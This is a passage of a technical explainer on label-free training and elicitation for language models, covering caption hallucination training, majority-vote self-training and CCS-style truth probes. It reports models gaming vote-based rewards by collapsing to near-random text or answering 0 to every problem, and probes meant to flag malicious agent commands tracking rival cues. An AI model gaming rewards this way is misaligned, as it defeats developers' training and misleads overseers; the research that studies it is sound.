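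Both changes are relative to the model before training, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). Lu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen caption's log probability then rises by 2 and the rejected caption's falls by 8, the loss drops to 0.31. The sentences before the replaced one are identical in both captions, so their log probabilities cancel out and the training signal comes from the injected sentence and what follows it.

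Training on about 23,000 pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 38.1% and its CHAIR-I from 13.7% to 9.2%. With 130,000 pairs, CHAIR-S fell to 23.2%. The smaller run took under nine hours on eight GPUs, and making the pairs took less than a third of that time. Using the reference captions from the source data set as the chosen answers gave the same CHAIR-S as using the model's own.

The details of the injection matter a great deal.

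| How the rejected caption was made | CHAIR-S after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% |
| Sentence about an object that often appears with the others | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% |
| Only the name of an object swapped | 49.6% |
| Sentence written without naming an object to invent | 66.7% |

Swapping only the names produces absurd sentences, such as one about a man holding a car, which the model can reject without learning much about its usual mistakes. If the model isn't told what to invent, it sometimes writes a sentence that happens to be true. Training then teaches it to avoid true sentences, which leaves it worse than it was without training.

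The standard method can also make this mistake, though less often. The program checks that the object it injects is missing from the caption, but it doesn't check the photo. If the caption of a kitchen photo leaves out a chair that is in the photo, the program may inject the chair as an "invented" object, and training then makes the model less likely to mention it.

To show that hallucinations come late in captions, Lu and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from the untrained model's captions. Deleting the fifth sentence lowered CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 37.0%, slightly below the 38.1% they reached by training on 23,000 pairs, which makes the gain from training look less impressive. The training pairs don't directly reward shorter captions, since both captions in a pair have about the same number of sentences. But every injected sentence follows one of about twenty stock patterns, such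 as "On the left, a … is present", so the model could lower its loss by avoiding such sentences, including true ones. Lu and colleagues report CHAIR without recall, so their results don't show how many real objects disappeared from the captions along with the invented ones.

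## How self-generated labels can reinforce a model's errors

Most of the methods so far take their labels from the model before the edit. A developer can also collect new labels from the edited model, train on those, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the labels are mostly right, each round improves the model that supplies the next labels. But on a question where the model prefers a wrong answer, each round makes it give that answer more often. Internal Coherence Maximization avoids this loop because its labels are final before training starts.

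### One question over several rounds

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 45% of its samples, the right answer in 35%, and a scatter of other answers in the remaining 20%. A majority vote over many samples will usually pick the wrong answer as the label. Training then rewards the samples that match the label. Say this multiplies the weight of the winning answer by 1.65, after which the shares again have to add up to 100%:

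new share of the wrong answer = (0.45 × 1.65) / (0.45 × 1.65 + 0.55) = 57%

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. While the vote stays fixed, training can multiply the winning answer's weight by at most e^(1/β), which is 1.65 when β is 2. A real training step achieves only part of that increase, so the shares change more slowly than in the table. The winning answer's share still approaches 100% as long as it keeps winning.

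The wrong answer may not keep winning. With 64 samples, the right answer would win the first vote about one time in six. That single round would raise it to 47% and cut the wrong answer to 37%, and the loop would then reinforce the right answer. Chance can therefore change the outcome when the two answers start close together, but it rarely does when one has a clear lead.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, rarely changed its initial answer when He and colleagues trained it on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They rewarded confident answers instead of using votes, but the two methods have much the same effect. On 22 of the problems, the model became surer of the answer it had started with, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

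A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes late reversals harder still. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the answers match the vote, this gives

- push on a matching answer = √((1 − v)/v)
- push on a dissenting answer = −√(v/(1 − v))

When 8 of 16 answers match, each matching answer gets a push of +1 and each of the others gets −1. When 15 match, the pushes are +0.26 and −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty on answers that disagree with the majority grows without limit as agreement rises, whether or not the majority is right. If 15 answers match and the remaining one is the only correct answer, it gets the largest penalty. Once all 16 agree, the push is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

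### Gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on large sets of maths problems and called the method Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and training rewarded the answers that matched the majority. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on separate competition problems with each of the three training sets they tried. With two of them, it did as well as training with gold labels.

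The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At 16 problems a step, the drop began before the model had seen every problem once. Agreement between the model's answers jumped just as accuracy dropped. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

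He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse, varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples. They also tried five label-free rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

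So rising agreement isn't a sign of progress, even before a collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster when training on votes than when training on gold labels, but accuracy was no higher.

### Answering 0 to everything

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report the clearest case of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, using votes among 16 of its own answers as labels. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

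At step 846, one problem was to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, about the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. Every sample gave the same final answer, so every sample received the full reward.

The one-question loop alone doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to the sucrose and wheel questions, because it would lead the model to settle on a separate answer for each. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) traces the constant answer to shared weights. Rewarding a final answer makes its tokens more likely, and the same weights produce the final answers to every other question. An answer that becomes slightly more common everywhere can start to win votes it used to lose, and each win makes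 it more common still. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem.

### Voting on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning applies the loop to the same questions that the model has to answer, without using their gold labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 32.7% to 73.0%.

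The gains were larger on easier problems. Before training, the model solved 22–26% of both the easiest and the hardest MATH-500 problems. Afterwards, it solved 95% of the easiest and 47% of the hardest. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose only from 7.7% to 15.8%. Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder test sets than on easier ones. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, voting slightly reduced another small model's accuracy, from 52.1% to 48.6%.

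Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model soon gave the same answer on each attempt, and then had nothing left to learn. They suggest that a large training set is riskier because new problems keep arriving, and giving the same answer to all of them is an easy way to be consistent. A small test set avoids that risk, but when the majority answer to a problem is wrong, training still tends to make it unanimous.

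### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Despite these failures, training on votes often recovers most of the gain from training on gold labels. In published results compiled by Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Self-Rewarded Training recovered an average of 81% of that gain across four models, ranging from 55% to 100%. A similar voting method recovered 83%. Test-time reinforcement learning reached 110%, but this overstates its success because it trains on the test questions and the gold-label comparison doesn't.

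These results are hard to reconcile with the one-question loop. Late in one of Wilson and colleagues' own training runs, the majority answer was right on only 35% of the questions, yet the model had improved.

They explain this by looking at whole batches. Training computes an update to the weights for each question, then adds up the updates for the whole batch and changes the weights once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

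A single wrong label does little damage. Wrong labels become dangerous when many of them change the weights in the same direction, so the number of errors matters less than how much they have in common.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into two parts:

update from votes = (1 − shrinkage) × update from gold labels + sideways part

Shrinkage is the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a smaller training step, so the model moves the right way but more slowly. Misdirection is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. Together they determine the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

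cosine = (1 − shrinkage) / √((1 − shrinkage)² + misdirection²)

Misdirection depends on how the errors add up across the batch:

misdirection² = ε × (e/g)² × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉)

- ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority.
- B is the number of questions in the batch.
- e and g are the typical lengths of one question's sideways error and of one question's gold update.
- ρₑ and ρ₉ measure alignment, or how far two questions' errors (ρₑ) or gold updates (ρ₉) point the same way on average. Zero means they are unrelated.

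With an error rate of 30%, equal lengths, a gold alignment of 0.02, a batch of 256 questions and no shrinkage, the denominator is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are unaligned, the numerator is 1, so misdirection² is 0.3/6.1, or 0.049, which gives a misdirection of 0.22 and a cosine of 0.98. If the errors are aligned at 0.045, the numerator rises to 1 + 75.8 × 0.045 = 4.41. Misdirection then rises to 0.47 and the cosine falls to 0.91.

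| Questions in the batch | Cosine with unaligned errors | Cosine with errors aligned at 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2,560 | 0.997 | 0.91 |

A larger batch removes almost all the effect of unaligned errors because they partly cancel while the gold updates add up. Aligned errors grow as fast as the gold signal, so their misdirection never falls below ε × √(ρₑ/ρ₉) = 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and the cosine stays at about 0.91 however large the batch is. Unaligned errors do less harm even when the error rate doubles to 60%, since the cosine at 256 questions is still 0.95.

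Even at a cosine of 0.91, the effect can build up over many steps. After 100 steps that each move the model one unit in the gold direction, aligned errors that keep pushing the same way will have carried it 47 units sideways. Unaligned errors that differ from step to step will have carried it only about 2.

In maths, the measured errors from voting were almost unaligned. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their alignment was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards, compared with 0.022 for gold updates on questions with a correct majority. After Wilson and colleagues corrected for the noise in finite batches, the direction of the vote update matched the gold direction to within measurement error across five models.

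This comparison covers only questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, since gold labels provide no signal when the answers are all right or all wrong. Voting still provides a signal on those questions, and when every answer is wrong, it rewards the most common wrong answer. Including those questions raised misdirection on Qwen3-4B-Base from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine hardly changed, so these extra errors also seem to be mostly unaligned.

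### Flipping labels on purpose

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory by corrupting gold labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped the marks on randomly chosen answers. In the other, they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine with the gold update. These estimates can slightly exceed 1.

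| Share of marks flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. With 30% of labels flipped, the expected update is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its original size. If the same number of labels are flipped based on text length instead, the update turns slightly away from the direction that gold labels would give.

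The length rule does more damage than the aligned errors in the worked example, probably in part because it affects some answers to most questions, while the example has errors on only 30% of questions. The length rule's alignment was also about five times that of the gold updates, which was only 0.008 for this model.

Labels from real votes differed from gold labels on 7.5% of answers and had a cosine of 0.997. Another method based its labels on one randomly chosen answer to each question. It mislabelled 18.9% of answers, slightly fewer than with the 20% random flips, but its cosine was lower, at 0.96. Choosing at random favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right, so the method's errors have something in common.

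### Gold labels still end ahead

Matching directions at each step didn't produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500.

| Measure | Gain from votes | Gain from gold labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points | 26% |

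Training on majority-vote labels mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. Training on gold labels did much more to correct wrong majority answers. The published recovery rates use single-answer accuracy, so they make voting look closer to gold labels than it is when measured by majority-answer accuracy. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap.

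Voting did correct some wrong majorities. Of 66 problems at the hardest level that had a wrong majority before training, 13 (20%) had a right one afterwards, compared with the 7% that would change from new samples alone. These problems weren't in the training set, so the corrections didn't come from labels on them. He and colleagues observed the same effect in a more extreme test. They trained a model on single problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

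Wilson and colleagues may not have seen a collapse because their runs were short. Their 20 steps covered about 5,000 questions, while Self-Rewarded Training peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. The errors from different steps also had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, so they were building up slightly faster than chance over the nine steps measured. A constant answer is the extreme form of a shared error, and the theory doesn't rule out one developing later.

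Repeating the same questions may speed this up. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a model returns to a question many times. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, models trained on the same 1,024 problems, repeating each about 30 times by step 500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths in these experiments when trained on votes. Wilson and colleagues had measured the same model before training and found that the update from its votes pointed in the same direction as the update from gold labels, so a good match at the start evidently doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

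### From maths to factual errors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, where mistakes are often specific to one problem. Misreading a diagram in one problem has little to do with mishandling a fraction in another, so the updates from these mistakes can cancel out.

Factual errors are more worrying. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample produces a wrong label with full agreement. Many misconceptions could come from a common habit, such as choosing the most famous name or the claim that appears most often online. Every wrong label would then strengthen that habit, much as the length rule pushed every question the same way. Unrelated misconceptions might do only limited damage. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test this.

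Self-generated labels seem especially likely to reinforce errors in image descriptions because, as Li and colleagues found, models tend to invent objects that usually appear with what the photo shows. If a developer trained a model on its own votes on whether photos contain chairs, the false "yes" labels on photos of dining tables would all strengthen the model's link between dining tables and chairs.

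Facts may also provide a weaker gold signal, because learning one author's birthplace doesn't help a model recall another's, whereas better algebra helps with many maths problems. If the gold alignment in the worked example were 0.001 instead of 0.02, even unaligned errors would reduce the cosine to 0.90 at 256 questions. A batch many times larger could still make up for this.

Rahman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from science questions. They replaced the gold labels on a random share of training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. On maths and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of labels replaced. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. So a strong model can tolerate many plausible wrong labels, at least when they fall on random questions and the rest are correct. But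 labels chosen by a vote among the model's own answers tend to be wrong where the model's beliefs are wrong, and there are no gold labels on other questions to offset the errors. When Rahman and colleagues used only these voted labels, only a model with extra maths pretraining kept its improvement on science.

Zhang and colleagues tested vote-trained models on everyday knowledge. After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on votes about a separate set of reasoning problems, its score on commonsense questions rose from 73.6% to 75.5%, the same as with gold labels. This suggests that such training doesn't damage general knowledge, but it doesn't show what happens when a model votes on facts.

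### Checking answers with a program

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. One remedy is to add evidence from outside the model.

Liao and colleagues do this in maths with a second language model that turns each answer's working into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the answer, that answer counts as several votes instead of one. Five worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Take 100 samples split as in the opening example, with 45 wrong answers that agree and 35 right ones. Suppose 9 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones pass the check:

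- wrong answer: 36 × 1 + 9 × 5 = 81 votes
- right answer: 15 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 115 votes

The right answer now wins, and the loop strengthens it instead.

This method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set, though usually by only a few points. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to 1.5 more problems solved on average. The gain was half as large when the second model judged the answers without running code.

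The checks can also be unreliable. The standard checker was right about 73% of the time, which is why counting only the answers that passed worked less well than giving them extra votes. With a weaker checker, the labels were less stable than with plain voting. A reliable checker can improve accuracy substantially. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, where a logic solver tested the answers, accuracy reached 78.5%, compared with 48.6% for plain voting. *JURY-RL* similarly uses the vote only to propose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether to accept it.

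No short program can confirm who wrote a novel or whether a photo contains a chair. Liao and colleagues suggest that a document lookup system could do this checking for other tasks, but it would need documents that don't contain the model's misconceptions.

### Keeping only clear majorities

Another option is to train only on questions where the model seems certain. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems by how often the original model gave its majority answer and kept the top third. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through this subset and roughly matched that of gold-label training on all the problems. Using gold labels to pick the easiest third worked similarly, so agreement among the model's answers was a good guide to difficulty.

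The filter has to use the original model, because after three rounds in the opening example the wrong answer makes up 79% of the samples and would look like a clear majority. The filter still lets through any misconception that appears in every sample, and it may drop a hard question that the model sometimes gets right.

Starting with a better model also helps. Voting produced no lasting gain in maths for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Rahman and colleagues trained its base version on 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Voting then produced substantial gains. But they had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this preparation relied on gold labels.

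### Keeping the labels fixed

Shafayat and colleagues also tried collecting all the votes from the original model and storing them before training. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary Self-Rewarded Training, but much more stable. The model can no longer get rewarded for giving the same answer to every problem, because the stored label for the sucrose problem doesn't change to 0 when the model starts answering 0.

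However, fixed labels don't correct existing errors. In the opening example, the stored label would be the wrong answer, and training would still reinforce it in every round.

Wilson and colleagues found another drawback of keeping the original model's votes. After 20 steps of training, they compared these old votes with fresh ones. The majority was right on 35% of questions with fresh votes and 33% with old ones, but the fresh votes delivered 98% of the gold update and the old ones only 63%. Old votes also caused slightly more misdirection. Fresh labels therefore seem better for a short run and fixed ones safer for a long run. Replacing the labels occasionally might be a reasonable compromise.

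A developer can also keep updating the labels but change which parts of the response training reinforces. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks training on the tokens of the final answer, so only the reasoning before it is reinforced. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this removes the drift towards giving the same answer to every question.

Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning more directly. At each step of a solution, they check which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A solution scores well if its own answer ranks first at most steps and does so early on. A solution whose working pointed to 68.4 g but whose final answer was 0 would probably score badly, at least at first. But on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with this reward and 67.8% with voting, a difference of only two problems.

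### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used gold labels to track accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on these problems as on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved nearly all of the gain.

A developer without gold labels would still see some warning signs. In Self-Rewarded Training, agreement between answers and distance from the original model both jumped when performance collapsed. But accuracy was already falling by then, so the developer would have to guess which earlier saved version was best and return to it.

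Early stopping also does not undo errors the loop has already strengthened. Stopping the opening example after three rounds would avoid a collapse, but the model would give the wrong answer 79% of the time, up from 45% before training.

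## When the automatic signal follows something other than truth

Even without a feedback loop, a label-free method can find a real, consistent pattern in the data that isn't the one the developer wanted, as ICM did when it judged the sun poems by some other idea of quality. The best-studied example is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed it to extract answers to yes/no questions from a model's hidden states, without using gold labels or the model's written output. They hoped it would find the right answer even when the model's output is false, for instance because training has taught the model to repeat a common misconception.

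### Scoring a pair of opposed statements

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the hidden state of the last token of each. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is a large difference but not an interesting one. To remove it, a program subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for the "No" states. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts a hidden state into a probability p that the statement is true, by minimising

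loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is consistency, which means that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. The second term is confidence, which means that one of the two probabilities should be close to 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
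| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could reach zero loss by giving every statement 0.5 if there were no confidence term, or by giving every statement 0 if there were no consistency term. To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences between paired states vary most, which ignores the consistency and confidence terms in the loss. This was right 70.1% of the time, so the accuracy of CCS seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, with little added by those two terms.

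### Why "Alice agrees" scores as well as "true"

Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by following any yes/no property of the questions. (Farquhar also led the later work on semantic entropy.)

Suppose a prompt contains an enthusiastic film review, followed by the sentence "Alice thinks it is negative." In the contrast pair, one version ends with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

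| What the probe measures | p("positive") | p("negative") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 |
| Whether Alice agrees with it | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0 |

Alice agrees with exactly one of the two statements, so her opinion meets both conditions perfectly. Any property, however arbitrary, that sorts questions into two groups also meets them perfectly.

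The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training will find one or that a single direction in the hidden states can express one. In practice, the result depends on which property stands out most in the hidden states, and the method gives no reason to expect that property to be truth.

### Which side is true

CCS also sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. A probe that gives the true statement 0.2 and the false one 0.9 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that was more accurate on the test set, so they used one bit of information from the gold labels.

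They also suggest a way to do without it. If two statements fall into different groups, one must be false, so a statement that joins them with "and" is false too. The group containing the combined statement is therefore the false one. They describe this only in principle, and it requires a model that handles such combinations reliably. The test also wouldn't help with a probe that follows Alice. She rejects a combination if she rejects half of it, so the test would identify the statements she rejects, which may not be the false ones.

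Methods that use the main direction of the pair differences have the same ambiguity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) proves that swapping the two statements in any pair can change only the sign of this direction. One sign may not suit all the data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found from affirmative sentences, such as "The Sun is a star", ranked true affirmative sentences above false ones 98% of the time, but did so for sentences containing "not" only 8% of the time. When Vicidomini combined pairs of both kinds, the main direction put true affirmative sentences on the same side as false negated ones. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" would therefore fall on the same side, perhaps because both link the Sun with stars.

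### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free methods pick up the wrong property, mainly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. Before this change, CCS, the main-direction method and a clustering method all classified the reviews well. Afterwards, they were right about 50% of the time. The main-direction and clustering methods sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

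In the next test, the prompt gave Alice's opinion of the review, also chosen at random. All three methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A probe trained on gold labels still worked well, so the hidden states contained the right answer.

The prompt did emphasise Alice's opinion, describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion about five times. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes tracked her opinion on new companies, but the other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

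Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion. A probe could get the same results by checking whether the prompt contains "positive" twice or contains "positive" and "negative" once each. In either case, the probe isn't measuring the review's sentiment.

### The 2026 stress tests

Real data rarely contain random bananas, and CCS is no longer the leading method. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before any chat training, and had them judge statements without written reasoning. The methods were of three kinds:

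- Prompting methods compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". A bootstrapped version labels some examples, puts them in the prompt with those labels, and then labels the examples again, several times over.
- Label-free probes include CCS and the main-direction method.
- Easy-to-hard probes train on gold labels for an easy task, here statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result transfers to harder ones.

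Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself, because bootstrapped prompting had given labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. They still used gold labels to choose the layer and, for the fully label-free probes, the sign.

### Cues that compete with truth

In the first set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. The prompt added, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, changing the punctuation of one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The model's hidden states contain information about tense too, so a rival property must be prominent, not merely present, to mislead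 a method.

A further test used naturally occurring properties from LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. The two properties were unrelated in this test. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still followed political leaning. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combine many probes. This may partly reflect the model's limited knowledge. A small model can often identify a left-wing statement from its wording, but checking a politician's claim takes specific facts that it may never have learned.

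A similar result occurred with online comments, where the task required no outside facts. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. A developer who relies on the prompt to specify the task can therefore get labels for a different task.

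### Training sets with almost no bad examples

Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. This imbalance will probably harm CCS, because CCS subtracts an average from the hidden states before training. Suppose one number in the "Yes" states is +1 for correct claims and −1 for wrong ones.

| Correct claims in the training set | Average | Correct claim after subtraction | Wrong claim after subtraction | Variance |
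|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

With a balanced set, this number varies a lot and is easy to find. When 99% of the claims are true, it has only 4% of that variance, so almost any other property will stand out more. When all of them are true, subtracting the average removes it completely. By the same argument, a training set of only wrong claims should be just as bad.

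On maths, only half of this prediction came true. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and the main-direction method did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others. The model's internal numbers for them would then vary, and subtracting the average wouldn't remove all the information.

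The test closest to a real safety problem used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The table shows the best AUROC scores that Canavan and colleagues report for telling safe sequences from malicious ones.

| Method | Training sequences | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe | None (number comparisons only) | 70 billion parameters | 0.87 |
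| Easy-to-hard probe | None (number comparisons only) | 8 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| CCS | 50% safe | 8 billion parameters | 0.75 |
| All other methods | 99% or 100% safe | Either | 0.75 at most |

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the work, reports that scores were low even with balanced sets and attributes this to rival properties such as answer length. A probe could also have got many sequences right just by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

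### Confidence where there is no right answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good signal should give them scores near the middle of the scale. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all scores

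with equal weight on maths and politics. Suppose the maths scores have a variance of 4, because right solutions score high and wrong ones low, while the political scores stay close to the same midpoint with a variance of 0.25. Relative confidence is then 2/2.125, or 94%. If the political scores are spread as widely as the maths scores, it falls to 50%.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct, and keeping only the confident labels would not remove these.

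A low score can have causes other than overconfidence. CCS partly learned to separate maths from politics, which moves the two groups' averages apart and increases the overall variance. If both groups have a variance of 4 and their averages are 4 points apart, relative confidence is only 25%. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture is unrealistic and its two halves unusually easy to tell apart. The result for bootstrapped prompting is more worrying, because a real dataset could easily contain a few matters of opinion among its factual questions.

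### Ensembles and easy examples

If the most prominent property is the wrong one, a less prominent one may be right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes and tried two ways of weighting them. The probes used either random directions or the main directions of the pair differences, in order of size.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The other method gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, the labelled number comparisons. The weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. The researchers also trained single probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and gold labels for the easy task.

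Ensembles of main directions didn't follow political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't solve the problem with online comments. None of the combined methods did well on all the tests. Easy labels have a clear advantage when the training data are unbalanced, because the probe doesn't need those data. But transfer from comparing numbers to spotting malware seems to depend heavily on the model, given the gap between 0.87 and 0.67 on the command sequences.

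The tests don't cover methods that fine-tune the model, models that deliberately interfere with the labelling, or consistency conditions stricter than those in CCS. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter conditions would be enough, because a capable model can represent many different people's beliefs, and each person's beliefs can be consistent too.

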